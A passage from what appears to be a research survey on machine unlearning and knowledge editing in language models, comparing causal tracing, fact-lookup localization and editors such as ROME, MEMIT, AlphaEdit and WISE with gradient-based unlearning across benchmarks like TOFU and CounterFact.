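The retraining standard uses a model trained without certain data as the benchmark, but that model may still do what worried its developer. For example, in October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

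The test is demanding. It uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot had traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

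The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. The version with the security data improved on that by 57.2 points, and the version without it by 47.7, about five sixths as much. Most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on the removed data. It probably came from general coding practice, since finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing one.

This is not a full retraining experiment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so both versions started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. A model trained from scratch without such material might score well below 81%. But for the data that Moonshot removed, the comparison is close to the one Yoon and colleagues ask for, and it uses a far larger model than most unlearning studies do.

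Suppose Moonshot had kept the 90.5% version and applied a perfect untraining method to it, with the removed data as the forget set. The resulting model should still exploit about 81% of the flaws, even though it would fully meet the retraining standard. To get a lower score, the developer would have to suppress the skill below the level of the reference model, or widen the forget set to include much of the ordinary coding data, which would make the model worse at programming.

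## Tests of whether locating a fact helps to change it

When Meng and colleagues used causal traces to choose ROME's layer, they compared layers only on average over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked each fact separately and found that an edit doesn't work better in the layers where that fact's trace is strong.

### Tracing scores and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact with windows of five MLP layers and scored each layer by the largest share of the lost probability that restoring it recovered at any token. The highest-scoring layer varied a lot between facts. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), but many facts scored highest in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

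They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, trying nine layers from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved. If p is the new answer's probability before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards, then

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p'(o^*) - p(o^*)}{1 - p(o^*)}$$

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.03 to 0.98 scores 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98.

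If traces showed where to edit, facts with a strong trace at layer 6, ROME's default, should be easier to edit there. The correlation between trace strength and editing success at that layer was −0.13, so these facts were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. This accounts for less than 2% of the variation in success between facts, and the correlation shrank to −0.006 with the measures that Meng and colleagues used. The correlation was also close to zero at most other layers.

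Hase and colleagues also pooled all the facts and layers and used regression to measure how much of the variance in the rewrite score was explained by the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%, even though the regression allowed its influence to vary by layer.

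The 94.7% explained by the choice of layer mostly reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer, and the overall spread of the scores implies that it was close to zero at the last. ROME fails there because it looks for a new output at the subject's last token, and no attention remains after the last layer to carry that output to the end of the prompt. Edits at the other layers succeeded so uniformly that no tracing score could have explained much.

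Tracing also added little in cases where success varied more and the choice of layer left much of that variance unexplained. On paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 30.3%. For MEMIT on the original prompts, adding them raised the figure from 67.7% to 67.8%.

Hase and colleagues got the same result with zsRE, with GPT-2 XL, and with another way of locating facts, in which they set MLP outputs to zero and measured how much the answer's probability fell. They also considered whether most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them, so they tested the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these, tracing added 0.2 percentage points.

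A correlational test like this can show that a score is a poor guide to where to edit, but not that tracing fails to locate where the model retrieves the fact. It could also miss a small benefit, because facts with strong traces may be harder to edit for some unrelated reason. The researchers chose which layer to edit but could only observe how strong each trace was, and the regressions don't adjust for how hard each fact is to edit in general.

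### Erasing a fact instead of replacing it

Causal tracing restores a true answer, which is quite different from inserting a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more tasks that change the prompt, the target answer or the direction of the edit. In their example, GPT-J correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain. They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column of the table shows the largest increase in explained variance from tracing with any of these methods.

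| Task | What the edit does | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Raises the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Raises the probability of the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Lowers the probability of "Spain" | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Raises the probability of "Spain" further | 1.1 points |
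| Fact Forcing | Raises the probability of "Spain" when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

Fact Erasure is the closest task to unlearning, because it lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying a new one. Hase and colleagues tested it on the 489 facts whose right answer had a probability of at least 2%. The results show no sign that location matters more for erasing a fact than for inserting one, even though an old answer presumably has to be removed from wherever it is stored, while a new one could be added anywhere. The choice of layer explained 85.7% of the variance with ROME and 92.5% with MEMIT, and tracing added no statistically significant amount with either method. On paraphrased prompts, tracing added at most half a percentage point with any method.

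Reversing the direction of the edit therefore did not make tracing useful. But Fact Erasure measures only how far the probability of "Spain" falls, so it doesn't distinguish an edit that removes the fact from one that leaves it in place and cancels it in another layer.

Tracing was most informative for Fact Forcing, a task that has little practical use but closely resembles causal tracing, with the same noisy prompt and the same correct answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the stronger relationship to the noise, because tasks with a clean prompt didn't show it, whichever answer they targeted and whether they raised or lowered its probability. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer.

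Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. One difficulty they point out is that a transformer's layers aren't interchangeable. Swapping them seriously damages the model, so it is surprising that an edit can insert a new fact at so many layers.

Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing. The traces drew attention to the last token of the subject, and on average ROME works better there than at other tokens. Their results also suggest that the best layer to edit depends on the goal of the edit. When they measured how well the model still predicted general descriptions of the subject, editing later layers tended to do less harm, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern for their other scores.

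### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Guo and colleagues replied that the problem may lie with causal tracing rather than with localization as such. Causal tracing is an example of what they call "output tracing", which scores parts of a model by their effect on the final answer. They argue that such methods tend to pick out the components that extract a fact from the hidden states and turn it into an answer. Editing only these components leaves the fact in the model, and a question in another format may still retrieve it by another route. They proposed instead editing the fact-lookup layers, the MLP layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject.

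They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with facts from CounterFact and a list of 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. To find the lookup layers for the athletes, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states after each layer. The probe can succeed only if the hidden states contain the sport in a readable form, so the layers where its accuracy climbs steeply are probably adding that information. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, and the researchers took the MLP layers in these ranges as the lookup layers. They left out some attention heads that also seemed to play a part.

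This method doesn't work for CounterFact, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. Guo and colleagues used path patching there, which corrupts the signal from one component to another and measures the change in the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's. They first found the attention heads and MLP layers that affect the answer directly, which they treated as the extraction components. They then corrupted the signal from each MLP layer to those components. If the gap changed a lot, they inferred that the layer was supplying the information the extraction components pass on, and counted it as a lookup layer.

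For each edit, they fine-tuned only the selected components. They compared components selected by causal tracing, by fact lookup and at random, keeping the number of trainable weights equal. They also tried training all the MLP layers and, separately, the whole model. Every selection performed about equally well on the prompt format used in training, which fits what Hase and colleagues had found, but differences appeared when they tested the models in other ways.

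In one test, Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sport they associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, then asked them to pick each athlete's sport from football, baseball, basketball and golf. Models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than the other models did, by more than 40 percentage points. The margin was small when the edits instead made every player of one sport a golfer. On CounterFact, models with edited lookup layers again gave the most new answers and the fewest old ones in multiple choice, and they gave the new answer for neighbouring facts slightly less often than the other models did.

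To test whether the old answers would return, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the changed athletes and then asked it about the other half. Models edited with the help of causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the old answers, while models with edited lookup layers recovered about 20%. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so a score below that suggests that many of the inserted answers survived the retraining.

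The lookup edits did clearly better than those based on tracing, but had much less of an advantage over editing without localization. In the same retraining test, training the whole model, all the MLP layers or a random selection gave competitive results. The other retraining tests showed little difference between the methods. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7% of the old answers. When the edit changed all the players of a sport to golfers, every model regained all the old answers, probably because relearning that half of the players play basketball suggested that the rest do too.

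Guo and colleagues also used probes to look for the old answers inside the edited models. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. After lookup edits, it found the original sport least often and the new one earliest. This test may favour the lookup edits somewhat, because they had used the same kind of probe to choose the layers. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or random MLP layers did about as well as the lookup edits.

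### The suppression task

In the experiments above, the models learned a new answer. In an appendix to the same study, Guo and colleagues tested a task closer to unlearning. They trained models to forget that certain athletes play basketball, without teaching them another sport. They used the loss −log(1 − p) and also trained the models to keep the other facts. The table gives the percentage of right answers, so lower is better in the two basketball columns.

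| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| Random selection | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |

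Attribution patching is a fast approximation of causal tracing. After the components it selected were changed, the model never gave the right answer on the original prompt, but it still picked basketball in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions.

Training the lookup layers lowered the multiple-choice score to 11.0%. Training the whole model lowered it to 19.6% and reduced general knowledge by about two points. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so both models chose basketball less often than a model with no information about the athletes would. It therefore isn't clear that the lower score represents better forgetting. The more convincing advantage of training the lookup layers is that the model kept slightly more of its other knowledge.

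Training the random selection hardly made the model forget anything, so it is a poor baseline for this task. Poor tuning may be part of the reason. In their editing experiments, Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings only for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, and reused the causal-tracing settings for the random selection.

Their explanation for why output tracing does badly is only partly convincing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and only 9% of those in the lookup layers, as they had predicted. But causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so its weaker results can't be due only to missing the lookup layers.

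### Changing an answer and making the change last

Hase and colleagues measured whether the model's answer changed on the edited prompt and on rewordings of it, while Guo and colleagues measured whether the change persisted in multiple-choice questions, after retraining and under probing. The results are compatible because an edit in almost any part of the network can change the answer, but edits in some parts leave the old answer much easier to recover.

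The two teams also used localization for different purposes. Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's own trace helps to choose a layer for that fact. Guo and colleagues selected lookup layers for whole sets of facts, so their results are not evidence that a separate search for each fact would help. Their practical advice is still similar. GPT-J and Gemma-7B both have 28 layers, and the lookup layers in Gemma-7B are in almost the same part of the network as the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J.

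The choice of layers seems to matter more for removing personal data than for correcting an outdated fact, because the removed data shouldn't come back when a user asks for it in a different format.

### Switching neurons off

Dai and colleagues tested their knowledge neurons by ablation, which means switching them off. Unlike a correlation, ablation can show that the neurons contribute to the answer. It doesn't show that they store the fact, that they are used only for that fact, or that changing their weights is the best way to edit the fact.

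In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues traced grammatical patterns to neurons, including BERT's use of "these" or "those" with a plural noun. The same neuron appeared for every pair they tested. Switching it off also made other plural words such as "several" less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't plural and just tends to occur with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words often appear together rather than a rule of grammar. Across the grammar tests shown in the main study, the intervention changed the model's choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of cases.

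Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME edits carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The Ottawa example is weak evidence for this because GPT stores the two directions of a fact separately even without an edit, but the toothache example is stronger.

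They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, but disagree with the broader suggestion that understanding how a model works may not help to change it. They think researchers have concentrated too much on MLP layers, and that an account that includes attention could still lead to better edits. The fact-lookup results give this view some support, because edits based on a more detailed analysis of the model lasted longer than edits based on tracing, although the longer-lasting edits changed only MLP layers.

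Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used ablation to compare five localization methods. For each passage that a model had memorised from its training data, they selected neurons with each method and switched them off. The best method, adapted from techniques for shrinking neural networks, made Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7% of the memorised tokens on average by switching off only 0.5% of its neurons. But with every method, it was difficult to erase the target passage without damaging the model's memory of others, so the selected neurons weren't specific to that passage.

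These results may not carry over to single facts. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that a model reciting a whole paragraph relies on many triggers closely tied to its general language abilities. A memorised passage is therefore unlikely to have a single location, even if a fact does.

### Data planted in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can't check directly whether a localization method is right. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting information in weights they had chosen. They used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each sentence, they trained a small random set of weight vectors to memorise it and froze the rest of the model. They could then count how many of the corresponding neurons each method found. The five methods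 ranked in the same order as in the ablation test, which suggests ablation is a reasonable way to compare them when the true location is unknown.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that identifying and modifying specific parameters can effectively remove unwanted knowledge. They concluded that it doesn't hold.

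In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by testing unlearning methods on data they had planted. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the trainable weights outside a few excluded parts of the model. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the researchers knew which weights an unlearning method should change.

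Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by the probability that a random weight from the forget groups shows more sign of the change than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and a perfectly precise one scores 1. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored highest of the existing methods, at 0.515. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, which had been given the true locations. An unlearning method can therefore do well on the usual tests without targeting the weights that hold the data.

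OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the forget groups' weights, scored 0.915. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether it also removed the data more thoroughly by training the unlearned models to answer questions about other people and then asking repeatedly for the forgotten details. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but OracleGrad and SimNPO resisted the attack equally well on numerical details, such as phone numbers.

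This is some evidence that changing the right weights makes forgetting last, as the fact-lookup experiments also suggest. But the experiment may exaggerate the benefit. OracleGrad and SimNPO use different training objectives, so location isn't the only difference. The planted data is also scattered at random, which disadvantages methods such as AlphaEdit that edit only a few layers. And because the forget and retain groups have separate weights, OracleGrad can erase one person's details without changing the weights assigned to people whose details it should keep.

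Even a perfect map of where a fact is stored might not prevent side effects, because in an ordinary model the knowledge to be forgotten may share weights with the knowledge to be kept. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines this problem by changing only the model and keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, models that kept the two kinds of knowledge more separate achieved a better balance between forgetting and retaining.

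Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could create such a separation from the start by confining the data to particular weights. But confining the data restricted what their own models could learn. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the personal details well enough to be useful for the tests. Even with 5%, they memorised fewer details than models trained without the restriction.

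## Controlled comparisons of editing methods used for unlearning

To compare editing with unlearning, researchers can keep the model, the facts and the editing method the same and change only the goal. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) did this with ROME and MEMIT. Later studies compare whole methods, which is closer to the choice a developer would face, but several things vary at once.

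### One editor, three objectives

Patil and colleagues chose facts that GPT-J already knew, 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, all with one-token answers. They edited one fact at a time and tried several objectives on each, so only the target vector v* differed between objectives. One objective suppressed the old answer, another inserted a false one, and a third, "empty response", raised the probability of the word "dummy". Insertion is useful for comparison, but the researchers wouldn't use it on sensitive questions in practice because they don't want a model to answer those wrongly.

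One measure was how much accuracy the model lost on CounterFact's neighbouring facts. Another was residue, which is how often the old answer was still among 20 candidates taken from the model's internal states.

| Editor and objective | Neighbour accuracy lost, CounterFact (points) | Old answer detectable, CounterFact | Old answer detectable, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, suppression | 8.74 | 22% | 41% |
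| ROME, empty response | 3.76 | 37% | 37% |
| ROME, insertion | 9.60 | 99% | 21% |
| MEMIT, suppression | 3.29 | 39% | 43% |
| MEMIT, empty response | 1.03 | 67% | 89% |
| MEMIT, insertion | 2.05 | 99% | 90% |

The ROME edits on CounterFact all achieved more than 99% of the possible change in the probability they targeted, so the differences between them don't come from some edits failing. Accuracy on randomly chosen facts fell by at most one point in every row.

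In ROME's algebra, the share of a change that spills over onto a neighbour depends only on the keys, so it is the same for all three objectives. Differences in damage must therefore come from the size and direction of the change. Suppression lowers the probability of an answer that the neighbours share. Insertion promotes a rival answer of the same kind, such as another country, and even a small shift towards it could change a neighbour's answer. "Dummy" is so improbable after a factual prompt that a small shift towards it probably has no visible effect.

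The empty response also did the least damage in GPT-2 XL, with both editors. When Patil and colleagues replaced ROME with fine-tuning in GPT-J, the empty response did 5.57 points of damage, compared with 27.02 for suppression. In Llama 2 7B, though, the advantage almost disappeared. ROME did 16.20 points of damage under suppression, 15.23 with the empty response and 15.50 under insertion. The empty-response and insertion edits were also weaker there, reaching only about 75% of the possible change.

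On CounterFact, insertion left residue (a still-detectable old answer) for more facts than suppression did in all five combinations of model and editor that used ROME or MEMIT. One possible reason is that an insertion objective is satisfied once the new answer ranks first, even if the old one is a close second. But with ROME on zsRE, insertion left residue for only half as many facts as suppression did. Whether suppression or the empty response left more residue also varied. In GPT-2 XL, ROME left residue for 36% of facts under suppression and 28% with the empty response.

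When Patil and colleagues changed the empty response from "dummy" to "I don't know" with ROME on CounterFact, residue rose from 37% to 55%, while the damage to neighbours fell slightly, to 3.20 points. They also tried an objective that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible in its intermediate layers as well as at the end. This cut residue to 1.7% but raised the damage to neighbours to 6.27 points. A rank-one update can therefore remove nearly all of this particular trace if its objective covers the internal states, which the three simpler objectives don't.

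### Five editors and four unlearning methods

*Editing as Unlearning*, a 2025 preprint published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, compares five editing methods with four unlearning methods. It treats forgetting as an edit towards a refusal, so the new answer in every edit was some version of "I don't know". The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL term on the retain set, and DPO with refusals.

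Two of the editors, GRACE and WISE, are designed for long series of edits. GRACE adds a codebook to one layer. Each entry pairs a stored hidden state with a replacement output, which the layer uses when a new input comes close enough to the stored state. WISE writes its edits into a side memory, a copy of some of the model's weights, and uses the copy only for inputs that seem to concern an edit. It spreads the edits over different subsets of the copied weights and then merges the subsets. Neither method changes the original weights, so the information in them remains, which is an obvious weakness if the goal is erasure.

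The researchers tested pretrained knowledge with 217 questions about real authors and world facts, 40 of which the model had to forget. To test fine-tuned knowledge, they trained the model on PISTOL's 400 questions about invented contracts and had it forget 20. The scores below are for Llama 2 7B and measure the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82 on the real facts and 1.00 on the contracts.

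| Method | Real facts: forget set | Real facts: retain set | Contracts: forget set | Contracts: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
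| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On the real facts, AlphaEdit removed most of the targeted facts and preserved most of the others, while gradient ascent left a model that answered nothing correctly. ROME and MEMIT also badly damaged the model, and GRACE hardly changed it. On the contracts, AlphaEdit erased three quarters of the retain set, and DPO had the best balance between forgetting and retention.

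When the number of contract questions to forget rose from 20 to 40, AlphaEdit's retain score fell to 0.01, but the model still scored 0.73 on real-world facts. The damage was evidently concentrated on the contracts the model was supposed to retain. AlphaEdit protects the directions that a sample of general facts uses, whereas these contracts were fictional and had companies and question forms in common with the ones to be forgotten. Gradient difference, which trains on the retain set, still had a retain score of 0.80.

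The editing methods' advantage on real facts also depended on the model. With Mistral 7B, gradient difference scored 0.00 on the forget set and 0.52 on the retain set, compared with 0.26 and 0.66 for AlphaEdit and 0.05 and 0.13 for WISE. By the simple measure of retain score minus forget score, gradient difference did best. *Editing as Unlearning* states that WISE and AlphaEdit beat all the unlearning baselines on pretrained knowledge, but by that measure they did so only with the Llama models. With Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit ranked first, scoring 0.85 on the retain set, but it also scored 0.52 on the forget set.

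*Editing as Unlearning* suggests that pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge may work differently inside a model, and that editing suits pretrained knowledge. The learning rates are another possible explanation. The researchers took those for the unlearning methods from the PISTOL study, so these methods may have done better on the contracts because the rates suited that dataset. With gradient difference, Llama 3.1 still scored 0.97 on the forget set, so it had forgotten almost nothing.

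The editing methods also had two disadvantages in this comparison. They didn't use the retain set, while three of the four unlearning methods did. And to save computing power, the researchers used 1,000 samples to estimate the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect old knowledge, though AlphaEdit's designers had used 100,000.

### Tailored refusals and merged questions

The researchers first picked refusals at random from a stock list, and some of the edited models gave strange answers. They therefore had the model write a refusal for each question before the edit, naming what the question was about. They gave it three examples to imitate, such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter."

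With 20 facts to forget, tailored refusals helped AlphaEdit on reworded questions, lowering its forget score from 0.21 to 0.10, but its retain score also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. WISE's forget score improved from 0.56 to 0.48 on reworded questions but worsened from 0.26 to 0.46 on the original questions, so WISE forgot less of what it was directly edited to forget. Twenty people also rated the answers. They found that the tailored refusals fitted the questions better with both methods and that AlphaEdit's answers seemed more trustworthy than before. They found WISE's answers slightly less trustworthy than before, though still the most trustworthy of the group.

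For ROME and MEMIT, the researchers relied on a difference between editing and forgetting. Ordinary edits each need their own new answer, but many questions can share one refusal. They joined several questions into a single prompt and made one edit for the whole group. With 80 questions to forget, groups of five reduced the number of edits to 16:

| Questions per edit | ROME: forget set | ROME: retain set | MEMIT: forget set | MEMIT: retain set |
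|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

With questions grouped in fives, both methods did about as well as AlphaEdit, which scored 0.11 and 0.75 on the same task. This suggests that the number of separate edits, rather than the number of facts, had been breaking the model. But only a narrow range of group sizes worked, since editing in pairs still broke the model and editing in groups of ten left most of the answers in place. A developer would have to find the right group size by trial and error, which would require retain-set questions.

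### Three kinds of target on TOFU

Hossain and Kagal tested ROME, WISE and an in-context editor called IKE on the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% forget set, again with Llama 2 7B. IKE changes no weights. It prefaces each question with examples that state the new answer, apply it to a rewording, and show a similar fact that should stay the same. It selects examples that resemble the question.

Besides "dummy" and false answers, Hossain and Kagal had GPT-4 write avoidant answers, many of which gave a fact about a famous author instead of the information.

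TOFU tests forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained model, which gives a p-value. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models. The utility score combines performance on the retained authors, real authors and world facts.

| Method | Target | Forgetting test (p-value) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME | "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
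| IKE | "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.338 |
| IKE | False answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| IKE | Avoidant answer | below 0.001 | 0.452 |
| WISE | "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.610 |
| WISE | False answer | below 0.001 | 0.603 |
| WISE | Avoidant answer | below 0.001 | 0.612 |
| Gradient difference | – | below 0.001 | 0.589 |

ROME passed the forgetting test with "dummy" as the target, but the edited model had only a quarter of the retrained model's utility. It gave the new answer to 98.5% of the edited questions, but on questions about the retained authors its answers had an overlap of 0.09 with the correct ones, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. With the longer false and avoidant targets, the edited model wrote gibberish and gave no output for many questions, so Hossain and Kagal could not compute its overall scores.

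IKE passed the forgetting test only when the edit target was a false answer, and the test may favour that target. Hossain and Kagal took the false answers from the wrong options supplied with TOFU, and the test compares a model's probabilities for right and wrong options. Making one of those wrong options more likely directly changes what the test measures, so the result is weak evidence that IKE makes a model resemble one that never saw the data.

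IKE would also be unsuitable for a privacy request if other people can run the model without the added examples, because IKE leaves the model itself unchanged. Some of the answers produced with IKE copied a question and its false answer from the examples. IKE could still be useful to a company that controls every prompt and accepts that the model will invent facts about the person who asked to be forgotten.

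WISE kept nearly all of the utility but did not make the model forget, partly because the experiment generated text from the original weights, so the edits never affected the written answers. When asked about an author's genre, the model gave the same correct sentence whichever target answer was used. When Hossain and Kagal checked the edits with the editing software's own accuracy measure, WISE had taken up 88% of the avoidant answers, 61% of the false ones and 10% of the dummies. *Editing as Unlearning* used the same software, but its WISE edits changed the generated answers. Comparing the two results is therefore not a fair test of whether WISE works better on pretrained knowledge.

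### What the editor protects

In 2026, Batorski and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of editors on TOFU. They gave ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ZeroUnlearn the same target vectors and retain-set statistics as their own method, GROM, so only the update rule differed.

ROME did much less damage in this test than in Hossain and Kagal's. When it was used to make Llama 2 7B forget 5% of the invented authors, utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. On the 10% task, which has the same 400 questions that Hossain and Kagal used, utility fell from 0.60 to 0.54, though this was with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. A likely reason for the smaller damage is the source of C, the matrix in ROME's formula that determines which directions an update avoids. Here C was estimated from text about the other invented authors, whose facts the model had to keep, whereas Hossain and Kagal used the standard settings,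 which estimate it from general text.

Tests by Lin and colleagues show a third outcome for ROME, in which it had almost no effect. When they tried to use it to remove 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama 3.2 3B, the average probability of the old answers fell from 22.1% to 21.9%, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 20.5%. In the same test, MEMIT reduced the probability of the old answers to 13.8% and AlphaEdit reduced it to 1.4%, although it was still 10.2% on reworded prompts with AlphaEdit. Batorski and colleagues ran the same testing software on 50 zsRE facts with Llama 3.1 8B and again found that ROME had no effect.

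It is hard to believe that ROME neither removed 1,000 facts nor harmed the model, since 400 TOFU questions were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The result is probably due to how this software applies or evaluates ROME's edits, so its ROME scores are poor evidence about how well editing works for unlearning.

### Stronger unlearning baselines

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, describes WISE and AlphaEdit as effective unlearning baselines, particularly for pretrained knowledge. But Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) found the opposite in *GONE*, which compared both with NPO, a method that *Editing as Unlearning* did not include. They used real facts from the public database Wikidata and kept only questions that the models could already answer. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B. A forgetting score of 1 means that none of the right answers remain.

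| Method | Forgetting, original questions | Forgetting, reversed questions | Score on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.728 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.746 |
| Gradient difference | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.908 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.938 |
| DPO | 0.628 | 0.366 | 0.783 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.289 | 0.514 |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.445 | 0.591 |

AlphaEdit and WISE caused more forgetting than gradient ascent and gradient difference but less than NPO and DPO, and they did the most damage to facts the model was meant to retain. WISE was the most effective on reversed questions, which give the old answer and ask for the subject. NPO removed the most answers to the original questions but barely affected answers to the reversed ones.

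This partly reconciles the two studies. Both found that AlphaEdit removes only about half of the targeted knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In *Editing as Unlearning*, it still did better than the other methods because gradient difference failed with the settings used. Dahal and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each trained method and included a stronger trained method. Editors therefore don't reliably have an advantage when the targeted knowledge comes from pretraining. Their relative performance also depends on which methods they are compared with and how carefully those methods are tuned.

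The scores on retained facts can't measure preservation alone, because NPO scored 0.938, well above the original model's 0.728. Unlearning may have made the model better at answering this style of question. The editing methods, however, scored far below the original model.

### When the metrics disagree

The same model can appear to forget well or badly depending on the metric. In Batorski and colleagues' comparison on TOFU's 5% task, AlphaEdit scored very well on word overlap and very badly on the other two measures of forgetting. The forgetting scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that less of the old answer remains. Extraction strength measures how readily the model completes an answer when given its beginning.

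| Model | Word overlap | Probability | Extraction strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| MEMIT | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

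AlphaEdit looks like the best editor in this table on word overlap and utility, but the right answers still had an average probability of 0.77 after the edit, and the model could complete them almost as easily as before. The edit seems to have changed how an answer starts without removing the rest. *Editing as Unlearning* ranked methods by word overlap, which may partly explain why it ranked AlphaEdit highly.

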